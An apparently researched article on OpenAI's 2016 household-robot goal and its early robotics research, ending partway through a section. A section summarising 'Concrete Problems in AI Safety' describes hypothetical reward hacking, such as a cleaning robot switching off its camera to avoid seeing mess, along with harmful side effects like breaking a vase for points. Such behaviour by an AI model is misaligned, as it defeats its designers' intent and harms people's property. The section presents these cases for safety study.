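# OpenAI's 2016 plan for a household robot and the start of its robotics research

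## What did OpenAI promise in June 2016?

On 20 June 2016 OpenAI, the AI research organisation that later released ChatGPT, published a short blog post titled *OpenAI technical goals*. Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk signed it. The second of its four goals was "Build a household robot". OpenAI planned to take a robot made by someone else and get it to do basic housework.

In June 2016, OpenAI was six months old. Its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, *Introducing OpenAI*, described it as a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, with no need to earn a return. Nine backers, including Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to "only spend a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Sutskever was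 the research director, and Brockman, who had come from the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Altman, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs.

The founders also wrote in December that AI might one day match people on "virtually every intellectual task". Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most of the intellectual or economic work that people do. In the June 2016 post, OpenAI did not use the term and described its mission as building "safe AI" and spreading its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. On a later "About" page, from when OpenAI had a full-time research and engineering staff of 60, the mission is to build "safe AGI". The launch text has also changed slightly. On OpenAI's site today, AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as possible",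 but the copy that the Future of Life Institute republished on launch day, Brockman and Sutskever's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), has "as is possible safely".

### Four goals and one metric

For Goal 1, the four signatories wanted a "living metric" of "how well an agent can achieve its user's intended goal" across many environments. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal, and an environment is the task in which it acts. OpenAI planned to build the metric from environments in OpenAI Gym, its own toolkit for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes.

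CartPole, one of the smallest tasks in Gym, shows how this works. A pole stands on a cart that can roll left or right. At each step the agent receives an observation (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed), pushes the cart left or right, and gets a point of reward if the pole is still up. The episode ends when the pole tips too far or time runs out. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns each observation into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an episode, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the number of steps. A robot's policy can have the same form, turning camera images and joint positions into motor commands.

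OpenAI released a public beta of Gym in April 2016. The collection included toy problems like this one, arithmetic puzzles, Atari games, the board game Go, and two- and three-dimensional robots. The robots existed only in a simulator, a program that calculates how objects would move and collide. Gym used a simulator called MuJoCo, whose makers had designed it for fast and accurate robot simulation.

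In *OpenAI Gym*, a white paper from the same month as the goals, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) distinguished two measures of how well an agent learns. Final performance is the average reward per episode once learning is over. Sample complexity is the amount of experience the agent needs to learn, which a researcher can measure by counting episodes until the agent passes some threshold, such as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. They stressed sample complexity because anyone with enough computing power can raise final performance, which turns the comparison into one of hardware. Similarly, OpenAI had declined to run traditional leaderboards because people can tune a program by hand to one task, and it cared about how general a technique was.

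For the metric, the signatories went further and wanted a "unified action and observation space", so that one agent could run in every environment. Gym did not yet offer this. A programmer started and stepped through every Gym environment with the same commands, but the observations and actions differed from task to task. An Atari game supplied screen images or the contents of the console's memory, while a simulated robot expected motor commands. An agent built for one would not work in the other. The post contains no formula for combining a game score with a robotics score, and no target number.

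There was a more awkward gap for the household robot. Among the future directions in their white paper, Brockman and colleagues listed connecting Gym to physical robots, which they hoped to do "eventually". The metric was to include robotics, but in June 2016 the only robots Gym could score were simulated ones. A real machine that had learned to clear a real table would have had no place on it. (Gym itself had a long life. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a successor toolkit that builds on it.)

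Goals 2 (the robot), 3 and 4 were projects, each with a team. Goal 3 was an agent that could carry out a complex task from an instruction in ordinary language and ask for clarification when the instruction was ambiguous. The signatories saw promising algorithms for question answering, parsing and translation, tasks that a program learns from examples labeled with the right answers. They saw none for holding a conversation or fully understanding a document, and they expected to need new "learning algorithms and paradigms". Goal 4 was a single agent able to solve any game in the initial version of the metric. The signatories credited the London laboratory DeepMind as their inspiration and predicted that the work would take significant advances in reinforcement learning and in generative models, which learn to produce data resembling their training data.

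One idea connected the four goals. Work on the projects was also supposed to produce general learning algorithms, which would make agents more capable, and the metric would measure the improvement. The signatories wrote that the projects had "shared cores", so that progress on one would probably help the rest, and that they had picked each for its potential to move the metric. This was a hypothesis about how research transfers, and the post offers no evidence for it. The signatories hedged by reserving a significant fraction of their research effort for fundamental work outside the projects, because they expected that "our current ideas will not be enough".

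### The wording of Goal 2

In the paragraph on robots, the signatories write that they are trying to get a robot, "off-the-shelf; not manufactured by OpenAI", to do basic housework. They grant that techniques for specific tasks already exist, and believe that learning algorithms can "eventually" become reliable enough to create a general-purpose robot, one that can do many different tasks, including new ones, without a programmer preparing it for each. As a reason for the choice, they write that robotics is "a good testbed for many challenges in AI".

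"Promise" is a slightly strong word, because the first sentence describes an effort under way and the second a belief about an unspecified future. It is also unclear how the two sentences relate. "Eventually" applies to the general-purpose robot and not to the housework, so OpenAI may have expected basic chores fairly soon and generality much later. Or the signatories may have thought that even basic chores would need a general-purpose machine, since no two kitchens are alike.

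The post gives no deadline, budget, robot model or list of chores for Goal 2. It also gives no test of success, whereas Goal 4 refers to "any game in our initial metric", which an outsider could check. A robot that wiped one counter in a laboratory might technically meet Goal 2, and one that kept a stranger's house clean for a month clearly would, but the post sets no threshold between them. The signatories added at the end that they were just getting started and that "the details may change".

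The emphasis on reliability fit the state of the field. The best-known housework robot of the time was BRETT, the Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks. It belonged to Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had advised OpenAI since its launch. NPR's *Robots Are Really Bad At Folding Towels* (2015) reported that Abbeel had begun his attempt seven years earlier. After years of work, his group had taught the robot to fold a towel in 20 minutes, and later in a minute and a half. Part of the trouble was that a robot has difficulty telling where the underwear stops and the towel begins in a heap of laundry. BRETT could still get stuck on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie. Abbeel told NPR that the things children learn by the age of ten "are actually the hardest things to get a robot to do".

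This was a technique for a specific task, in Goal 2's terms, and it shows how far the field was from a general-purpose machine. But OpenAI also saw some reason for hope in the same robot. Its Gym announcement had cited BRETT, along with DeepMind's Atari and Go programs, as a case where reinforcement learning with deep neural networks worked without many assumptions about the task, and so might carry over to other settings.

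### How the press and roboticists took it

In Goal 2, "off-the-shelf" meant that OpenAI would buy the robot hardware and supply the learning. Some of the coverage misunderstood the word "build", which appears in the goal's heading but not in the text beneath it. In Fortune's *Elon Musk May Have A Robot Up His Sleeve*, Vanian (2016) reported that OpenAI was creating an "off-the-shelf" robot "that others can manufacture", and that designing it outside a company was meant to speed up innovation. Any doubt should have gone by 22 July, when Keay (2016), in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI is turning warehouse bots from Fetch Robotics*, reported on the machines OpenAI was adapting.

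Other reporters were more accurate. VentureBeat quoted the sentence. Business Insider's *Elon Musk's $1 billion nonprofit wants to build a robot* explained that by "build" OpenAI meant customising an existing machine, but weakened that explanation by speculating that Tesla might manufacture OpenAI's robot designs. Griffin (2016) wrote in the Independent's *Elon Musk’s openAI project says it is working on a robot* that the robot would use components from elsewhere, which OpenAI would program. Griffin also presented the robot as a test of whether OpenAI could make AI "that won't kill us". The signatories had not given that reason. They described OpenAI's mission as building safe AI, but the robot paragraph is about learning and reliability, not safety.

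SiliconANGLE's *Musk’s OpenAI plans on building a household robot and AI agent* (2016) made a smaller error about timing. It reported that OpenAI believed it was "now possible" to develop the algorithms for a general-purpose robot, but the signatories had written "eventually". Few reporters remarked on what the post left out. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's non-profit OpenAI wants to build a household robot* noted that it specified neither the type of robot nor the tasks, and Groden, in *What Kind of Domestic Robot Will OpenAI Bring to Our Homes?*, added that nobody knew whether OpenAI meant to sell the robot. Groden also described the competition fairly: a robot in Munich that cooked a Bavarian breakfast, another that watered plants, and another that served drinks. Each did one or two jobs, often with a person guiding it, and in Groden's view nobody could combine them into one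 machine without making it too large, too expensive and too complex.

The most useful response came in August, when MIT Technology Review's *The Robot You Want Most Is Far from Reality* (2016) drew on people who worked on the problem. It wrongly called OpenAI Musk's "robotics institute", but it explained in some detail what housework requires of a robot. Maya Cakmak, a computer scientist at the University of Washington with a three-year, $400,000 grant to study a cleaning robot, said that cleaning differs from the usual robotics problem of picking up and moving objects. The robot has to control the tool's angle, pressure, speed, distance of movement, and orientation relative to the dirt. A curved countertop requires different motions from a flat floor. The robot must also choose the right tool, such as a sponge for spilled juice, a feather duster for shelves, or a stiff brush for soap scum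 in the shower.

Cakmak used programming by demonstration, in which a researcher shows the robot's vision system how to clean something and the robot imitates the motion. Near the end of the grant's first year, Cakmak's group was practising with coloured aquarium crystals as "test dirt" and trying to get the robot to apply a demonstrated motion to new tools and messes. They also wanted it to recognise the "state of dirt" before and after cleaning. Recognising dirt also matters for OpenAI's approach, reinforcement learning, although Cakmak did not discuss it. Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every attempt. A program can calculate that reward in a simulator, where the position of every object is available, but in a kitchen a person or a sensor first has to determine whether the counter is clean.

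Ilker Yildirim, who worked on computational models of perception and cognition at MIT, admired Cakmak's demonstrations but thought that cleaning several rooms with several tools would require a machine to understand its environment much more fully. Cakmak herself thought household robots would not become truly autonomous until people redesigned their houses to suit them, for instance by adding hallway markings that a robot could use to find its position. Because every house is different, she also expected that owners would need to be able to reprogram their robots, and she was working on making that easier for people with no technical background. OpenAI hoped that a learning algorithm could adapt robots to people's houses instead.

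## Why did a nonprofit seeking general intelligence want a robot to do housework?

OpenAI's founders may have wanted a problem hard enough to push them toward general algorithms. This is the only argument in the June 2016 post ("a good testbed"), and their other writing from the time mostly fits it. They may instead have thought that intelligence needs a body, or wanted to give people something useful, in keeping with a mission to spread AI's benefits.

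### Robotics as a testbed

The signatories did not explain what made robotics a good testbed. Josh Tobin, a Berkeley graduate student who worked on robotics at OpenAI, gave a partial explanation in Statt's *The next big leap in AI could come from warehouse robots*, a June 2017 article for The Verge. He said that robotics makes researchers work with "the actual data" that an intelligent agent ought to be able to handle, such as unfamiliar textures and tiny motor movements. An Atari game has one screen and a few buttons, whereas a cleaning robot, as MIT Technology Review pointed out, has to work out what kinds of mess a house contains, plan a route from room to room and cope with surprises. Hand-written rules could not cover every case, so a program that managed all this would probably have some general ability.

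Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who led its robotics work, said in a 2021 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*, that researchers had been making simulated humanoids walk for years and none of it worked in reality. He was explaining why OpenAI took up the video game Dota 2, where success against people who devote their lives to the game would be undeniable, so his argument was for a hard test, but not necessarily a physical one.

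The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had argued this at length in the 1990s. In *Intelligence without Robots*, he proposed operating systems and databases as real-world environments for agents, because they cost less to experiment with, require less expertise, and let researchers avoid many difficult but peripheral hardware problems. This is a good objection to relying on robots alone, but OpenAI also had projects on language and games. A robot's usefulness as a testbed was a reason to include one among those projects, though it doesn't show that OpenAI needed one.

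### Did the founders think intelligence needs a body?

No founder seems to have made this claim in 2015 or 2016, either in public or in the emails that have since come out, some of which are partly redacted. It is absent from the June post and from *Introducing YC AI*, a draft of the launch announcement that Brockman sent Musk in November 2015, when the project still belonged to YC Research, Y Combinator's research arm. The draft gives "beneficial AGI" as the long-term goal and breakthroughs in unsupervised and reinforcement learning as the next steps, and doesn't mention robots.

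In January 2016 the team answered questions on Reddit, and Futurism republished a selection. Sutskever's near-term research plans were generative models, algorithms that infer other algorithms from data, and new approaches to reinforcement learning. Someone asked Andrej Karpathy, another founding member, whether a vastly faster computer would quickly produce AGI. He thought not, and added that even with thousands of robots collecting data, "we still wouldn't know what software to run on them", which suggests he didn't think a body was what AI was missing.

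Karpathy had been more sympathetic to the idea a few years earlier. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) discussed a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing a foot on the scale while a man weighs himself. To get the joke, a program would have to know how scales work, what the man cannot see, and that people are sensitive about their weight. Karpathy concluded that "we may also need embodiment", meaning a body that senses and acts in the physical world. This is the closest statement to the claim from a founding team member, but he wrote it three years before OpenAI existed and did not sign the June post.

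The full argument that intelligence needs a body is much older. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols that stand for things in the world. He argued that the right symbols depend on the task. A program that solves the classic puzzle of a monkey reaching for bananas might use symbols for boxes, bananas and "above", but these don't help it decide whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks instead proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. Such a system needs much less internal description of the world, because "the world is its own best model" and is always up to date.

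Brooks also argued from how long different abilities took to evolve. Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. By Brooks's dates, agriculture is some 19,000 years old and writing less than 5,000. He reasoned that since moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, they must be the hard part, and language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and sense. He rejected the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers can work on them directly, because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones.

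That answer depends on the robots of 1990. The time an ability took to evolve is also a doubtful measure of its difficulty, since evolution has no goals and language may have been of little use earlier.

Brooks and Stein (1993), in *Building Brains for Bodies*, planned a machine with vision, hearing and dextrous hands that would learn to "think" by building on bodily experience. By 2017 the startup Kindred was trying to make a business out of a similar belief. Its founders, Suzanne Gildert and Geordie Rose, had worked together at the quantum computing company D-Wave. Rose told Statt that real progress in AI had to start by "grounding your ideas in the physical world", and that thought was a side effect of brains that evolved to control bodies. Gildert did not believe that a chatbot without a human-like body could pass for a person. (Language models have since made that look wrong.)

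Kindred's first product was the Orb, a robot arm in a glass case that sorted warehouse goods. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset guided the gripper to an item and grasped it. Software then controlled the arm as it lifted the item, scanned its barcode and dropped it in the right bin. Kindred recorded data every time a person operated the arm, and planned to use it to automate more of the job. Vanian (2017) reported in *Futuristic Robots Are Lending Their Hands in Gap's Warehouse* that the clothing company Gap had agreed to a trial in a Tennessee warehouse, and that Kindred had raised $28 million in a round led by the Chinese company Tencent. The trial and the funding are signs of commercial interest in sorting, but they don't show that sorting leads to general intelligence.

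Kindred and OpenAI both used reinforcement learning and had people demonstrate tasks in virtual reality. But Brooks and Kindred believed that a body had to come first and that abstract abilities would grow out of it. OpenAI worked on games and robots at the same time because, in Statt's account, it saw them as complementary. If the founders had believed that language and reasoning depend on bodily experience, it would have been strange to start a language project alongside the robot with no plan for one to build on the other.

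The belief has persisted since OpenAI's early years, even after the rise of chatbots. In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl propose embodied AI as the next fundamental step toward AGI and contrast it with large language models.

### The bet on self-generated data

The technical plan is easier to reconstruct than the philosophy. In November 2015 the prospective founders met in Napa. Zaremba told Weights & Biases that Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Karpathy and the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman were there, and that they discussed the steps to AGI and what was missing. (Altman also asked everyone at the table why we have seen no aliens.)

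In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman recalls writing down a three-point plan that month: solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning (finding structure in unlabeled data), and gradually learn more complicated things. It is unclear whether he wrote it in Napa or just around the same time. The third point is so broad that it would cover a household robot and almost anything else.

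During its legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published an email exchange from 19 February 2016. In it, Musk was surprised that the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts", and suggested linking many neural networks together. Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several problems. He said AI also needed unsupervised learning, transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to do another) and lifetime learning (continuing to learn over a long period), and that the field was doing "pretty badly with language". He wrote that "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", and that large computing clusters would help but mattered less.

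Sutskever did not mention robots in that reply, but a household robot would run into every problem on the list. Its cameras produce a constant stream of unlabeled images, what it learns in one kitchen has to work in the next, and it must learn new chores without forgetting the old ones. This connection is an inference, but it gives the phrase "a good testbed" a specific meaning.

Zaremba told Weights & Biases in 2021 that when OpenAI started its robotics work, the team expected to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". Self-generated data is data that the agent produces by acting, so each improvement in the policy yields new and usually better attempts to learn from. Nobody has to label images or write down correct motions. This had an obvious appeal for an organisation that did not own data on the scale of Google's or Facebook's, though Zaremba did not give it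 as a reason.

A physical robot generates data slowly. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* listed three ways around this: use huge fleets of robots, make simulators more realistic, or vary the simulator at random so that a policy learns to cope with differences, including those between simulation and reality. OpenAI's researchers increasingly favored random variation. Most of the training would therefore take place in simulation, contrary to Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model.

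By the following year Sutskever had become enthusiastic about self-play, in which agents generate their own training data by competing against copies of themselves. His update to Musk and Brockman of 12 June 2017, which OpenAI also published, has a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". Each agent always faces an opponent about as good as it is, so the challenge grows with its ability, in principle without limit. Simple rules can lead to very complex strategies, which Sutskever called getting "something out of nothing". The team had already trained simulated ant-shaped robots to wrestle, in the hope that fighting would teach them dexterity.

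Housework has no winner, and no opponent that gets harder to beat as the robot improves. Self-play might teach a robot to move well, but the reward for cleaning a kitchen would have to come from somewhere else. The update had a separate section on robotics, which included plans for a robot hand. A month later Sutskever wrote that researchers would probably find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation", an approach very different from Brooks's. He still listed transfer among the missing ideas.

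Zaremba's remarks need some caution because he made them while revealing that he had disbanded the robotics team, which Oitzman (2021) reported that July in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*. By then he thought that pre-training, in which a model first learns from a very large body of existing data, was a far cheaper way to make models capable. Hindsight may have made the original bet sound more definite than it was. Zaremba also said in the interview that OpenAI had started "all sorts of projects" at the beginning without clarity about what it wanted to build, so the robot may have been partly a guess.

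### A useful robot, or an impressive one?

Commentators often linked the robot to OpenAI's mission of spreading the benefits of AI widely, since a robot that did the chores would plainly benefit people. The founders did not make this link, at least in the paragraph about the robot. They came closest in YC Research's draft, which gives "an AI that manages your house" as an example of the narrow AIs already extending what people can do. They hoped for a future in which many independent AGIs work with many different people. But that passage is about where AI in general should go, and an AI could manage a house without a robot.

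OpenAI's early plans for sharing were about research. In its launch post, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. When a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would also do practical work such as medical diagnosis, Sutskever answered that it would focus mainly on basic research, and that a healthy community was already applying machine learning to such problems. He said in another answer that OpenAI also wanted to show what its algorithms could do "in significant applications". A robot that did housework would be such a demonstration. The plan lacked the manufacturer, price and way of reaching customers needed to get robots into people's homes.

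There was also some pressure to produce an impressive result. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows how much the founders worried about hiring. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that the announcement's whole point was to attract top talent. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

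In the February exchange about missing ideas, Musk wanted something significant within six to nine months, enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". Sutskever thought a conventionally significant result was achievable in that time, but one that changed the field would take longer. The technical goals followed in June. No email shows that OpenAI chose a housework robot to attract attention, though such a robot would certainly have done so. Zaremba told Weights & Biases that OpenAI did not pick projects for their publicity value. He would probably have said so either way, but the fact that the goal made headlines is not enough to show that publicity was the motive.

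### The cleaning robot and AI safety

Safety was also part of the mission, and at least one founder had connected it with robots. In the Reddit session, Sutskever illustrated the problem of controlling AI with a hypothetical capable robot whose reward function is a large neural network. He said it might be hard to predict what such a robot would want to do.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave a more detailed treatment on 22 June 2016, two days after the technical goals appeared, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. Olah (2016) described the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Schulman was the co-author from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the lead author, was then at Google Brain but had moved to OpenAI by the end of August, when the Future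 of Life Institute (2016) interviewed him. There is no sign that anyone coordinated the paper with the post, and people could easily think of a cleaning robot independently.

Amodei and colleagues were interested in accidents, in which a system does something harmful instead of the task its designer had in mind. A cleaning robot might break things on its way to a goal. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It might throw out a stray phone with the candy wrappers because nobody has time to check every decision. It might also experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they are dangerous.

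Breakages, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls negative side effects, show why it is difficult to design a robot's reward. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. If walking around a vase takes three seconds longer than knocking it over, the robot scores 0.3 points more by knocking it over, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also need penalties for damaging the sockets, the walls and everything else in the room.

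A general penalty for changing things looks better, but it would give a robot in a home a reason to stop the family from cooking dinner. The robot would maximise its task reward minus λ·d(sᵢ, s₀), where s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sᵢ is its state now, d is the distance between them and λ sets the size of the penalty. It would therefore lose points for any change to the room, including changes the family made.

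The designer could instead compare the future under the robot's policy with the future if the robot had done nothing, so that the robot is penalized only for its own effects. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through lifting a heavy box. Measuring distance is also difficult, because a spinning fan is either constant or always changing, depending on how one describes it.

Another idea in the paper is to penalise the robot for having influence at all, so that it does not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, which is roughly how precisely the agent can control what happens. It does not track harm very well, since a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit because the agent can only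 press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment might even break the vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested learning the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. This resembles OpenAI's hope that its projects would share general algorithms, but their paper proposed the idea for future research and reported no results.

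Researchers could test any of these ideas without a robot. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the side-effects problem into a small computer game based on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, but a separate performance score subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves one in a corner, because it cannot undo those moves.

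## Who was hired, and what did the first robots learn to do?

OpenAI's first robotics group was small. Several members came from Abbeel's laboratory at Berkeley, and several others had mostly written software. Between October 2016 and October 2017, the group published experiments in which robots from Fetch Robotics, a supplier of warehouse machines, picked up, pushed and stacked simple objects on a table rather than doing household chores.

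### Programmers and Berkeley researchers

In a February 2016 email to Musk, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman wrote that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Zaremba, who led the robotics work, about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock.

Abbeel and Sergey Levine both worked on robot learning and advised OpenAI from its launch, but only Abbeel is an author of the group's early papers, including every one of them. He soon took leave from Berkeley to work at OpenAI full-time. OpenAI said when it announced the move that he would explore ways to combine unsupervised learning with reinforcement learning, but it did not mention housework.

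Others in the group also had ties to Berkeley. Bradly Stadie and Josh Tobin, the graduate student who later explained the appeal of robotics to The Verge, belonged to both OpenAI and Berkeley. Yan Duan and Jonathan Ho did their robotics work at OpenAI while they were members of Berkeley's AI laboratory.

The software people arrived in 2016. In *Team update*, Brockman introduced Marcin Andrychowicz, who had won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics and had worked on deep learning for a year. Jonas Schneider was a recent graduate and former Stripe intern who had done much of the engineering on Gym. Jie Tang had worked on autonomous helicopters in Abbeel's laboratory before spending almost five years at Dropbox, where he led the file-synchronisation team. Brockman did not say who would work on robots. Schneider is listed as an author on all four of the group's main early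 papers, Andrychowicz on two and Tang on none.

The same update introduced Paul Christiano, a Berkeley PhD student who had won prizes in theoretical computer science and written extensively about AI safety. He is the first author of the group's first paper. Trevor Blackwell, a founding member of OpenAI who had earlier run his own robot company, Anybots, also worked on that paper but not on the next three.

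Bob McGrew and Peter Welinder had joined by May 2017. Welinder had wanted to study robotics as a graduate student, but decided against it because building the robot would have taken most of his PhD. He instead founded a photo-organising startup, sold it to Dropbox and ran machine learning there. In a later podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Peter Welinder*, he recalled that the group wanted to build general-purpose robots but "didn't know at all what we were doing". They were fairly sure only that deep learning would be a big part of the work, and thought reinforcement learning probably would be too.

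OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people worked in its robotics group in these years. The whole organisation had 55 people in July 2017, according to an email from Sutskever. Twenty people signed the group's May 2017 blog post, including Brockman and Sutskever, who had other jobs. Ten signed the October post. Welinder later said the best size for the team was 10 to 20 people.

### A very expensive robot arm

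When Keay reported on the Fetch robots in July 2016, the press expected them to do household chores. Inhabitat wrote that they could soon learn the best way to fold laundry or wash dishes by trial and error, sometimes over thousands of attempts. Marc Deisenroth, who taught machine learning at Imperial College London, imagined a robot vacuum cleaner that also ironed shirts and made breakfast.

The Fetch robot was a reasonable choice for this. It had wheels, depth sensors, a laser scanner, and a seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper. It stood just under five feet tall at full stretch. But Welinder told Weights & Biases that it became "a very expensive robot arm" because the group screwed it to the floor so that it couldn't move.

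The group also relied less on trial-and-error learning than press coverage suggested. In three of the four main papers, the new part of the system learned from examples with known answers. Only the fourth, on Hindsight Experience Replay, was about reinforcement learning, and its trial and error took place in a simulator.

### Correcting the simulator's errors

Practice in simulation is faster and safer than practice on a real arm. But simulators model friction, mass and the play in the gears slightly inaccurately, so a policy that works in simulation often fails on the real arm. Making it work on the real arm is called simulation-to-reality transfer. In *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016) assumed that a policy learned in simulation produces the right overall movement but the wrong motor commands for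 the real robot.

At each moment, their method asks the simulated policy for an action but does not send that action to the robot. The simulator first calculates ô, the observation that would follow if the simulation were accurate. A neural network φ then takes ô and the recent history h of observations and actions, and outputs the command that should bring the real robot to the same place:

a = φ(h, ô)

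Suppose a command turns the simulated elbow by two degrees, but friction limits the real elbow to one and a half. The network should then output a stronger command. The network is an "inverse" model because it works backwards from a desired result to an action.

To train the network φ, the researchers ran the target robot with a poor early version of it, added occasional random actions, and recorded which action led to which observation. They then trained φ on these records and repeated the process. They stopped an attempt early if the robot strayed far from the intended path, since data from there would be little use.

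They first tested the method between two simulators with different physics. With no added motor noise, a simulated humanoid needed about 13,000 to 16,000 samples to reach three quarters of the original policy's performance, compared with about 70 million for learning from scratch. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage because it leaves out the training of the original policy.

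For the physical test, a Fetch arm swung quickly back and forth while a bungee cord pulled at its middle. Over ten trials, it deviated from the simulated path by 3.72% on average. A standard controller, which corrects errors according to their size and how fast they are changing, deviated by 4.49%. The deviation was about a sixth smaller, but the test covered only one movement, and the arm didn't touch any object. Christiano and colleagues also noted that they had assumed simulated observations would closely match real ones. This is reasonable for joint positions but not for camera images.

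### Random textures and a can of Spam

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues made the simulator's camera images more varied instead of more realistic. They reasoned that if a network trains on enough strange-looking scenes, the real world may look like another variation.

Their network took one webcam image and estimated the position of an object on a table. For every training image, the simulator randomly changed:

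- the colours and patterns of the objects, table, floor and robot
- the number, position and angle of the lights
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the objects' positions, and the number and shape of up to ten irrelevant objects

Each pattern was just a flat colour, a blend of two colours or a checkerboard. The simulator placed the object, so its true position was already known, and training reduced the squared distance between that position and the network's estimate.

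Tobin and colleagues trained detectors for eight shapes, such as cones and cubes, and tested them on 480 real photographs. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Accuracy fell sharply when the training images used fewer than 1,000 random textures. When the training images had no irrelevant objects, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

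The researchers then put two of their most accurate detectors on a Fetch robot, which picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in increasingly cluttered scenes. With a detector for a can of Spam, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts among groceries that had not been in the training images. These are good results for networks trained without real images, but the networks supplied only the object's position. Existing motion-planning software moved the arm, and the robot used a fixed grasp. The table's height was also the same throughout training, so the networks only had to locate the object on a flat surface.

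In the closest precedent, Fereshteh Sadeghi and the adviser Levine had trained a policy in varied simulated scenes and used it to fly a real quadrotor down hallways. Tobin and colleagues then showed that the same idea could be precise enough for grasping.

### Stacking blocks after one demonstration

A household robot also has to be told what to do. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) wanted robots that could do useful tasks such as "tidying up a home or preparing a meal", and proposed to teach each new task with a single demonstration. They considered giving instructions in words, but thought language systems were not yet good enough to describe a complex task to a robot. The roboticists were working around a problem that OpenAI's language project had not yet solved, although OpenAI had hoped in 2016 that progress on one project would help the others.

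They tested the idea on block stacking. Each arrangement of towers counted as a separate task. For example, "ab cd" meant putting block A on B and block C on D. They collected 1,000 demonstrations for each of 140 training arrangements and used another 43 arrangements for testing. Each arrangement had 2 to 10 blocks.

Each training example used two demonstrations of the same arrangement of blocks, built from different starting positions. The network received one full demonstration and a single moment from the other, and had to predict the action taken at that moment. Copying the movements would not work because the blocks were in different positions, so the network had to identify the stacking order and tower shapes that the two demonstrations shared.

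In simulation, the policy was almost perfect on arrangements that needed few moves, including ones absent from training, but it got worse as the number of moves grew. The demonstrations came from a block-stacking program that the researchers had written by hand. This program usually did better than the policy, though it also failed often on the hardest arrangements. The experiment shows less about housework, because nobody had a program that could tidy a home 1,000 times to produce demonstrations. People could have recorded them instead, but far more slowly.

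In May 2017 the group combined this network with Tobin's vision method on a physical robot. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset stacked virtual blocks, and the robot then built the same towers from real blocks that started in different positions. OpenAI's *Robots that learn* (2017) reports that the system could follow a person's demonstration even though it had trained only on tidier demonstrations produced by the program. The post gives no success rate for the physical robot.

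### Learning from a missed push

The group still wanted reinforcement learning to work on such tasks, but OpenAI later admitted to having spent "a number of months unsuccessfully trying". The difficulty was that these tasks rarely produced a reward to learn from. A simulated walker can earn a little more reward for every extra centimetre it covers, but an arm moving at random will almost never put a box in the right place.

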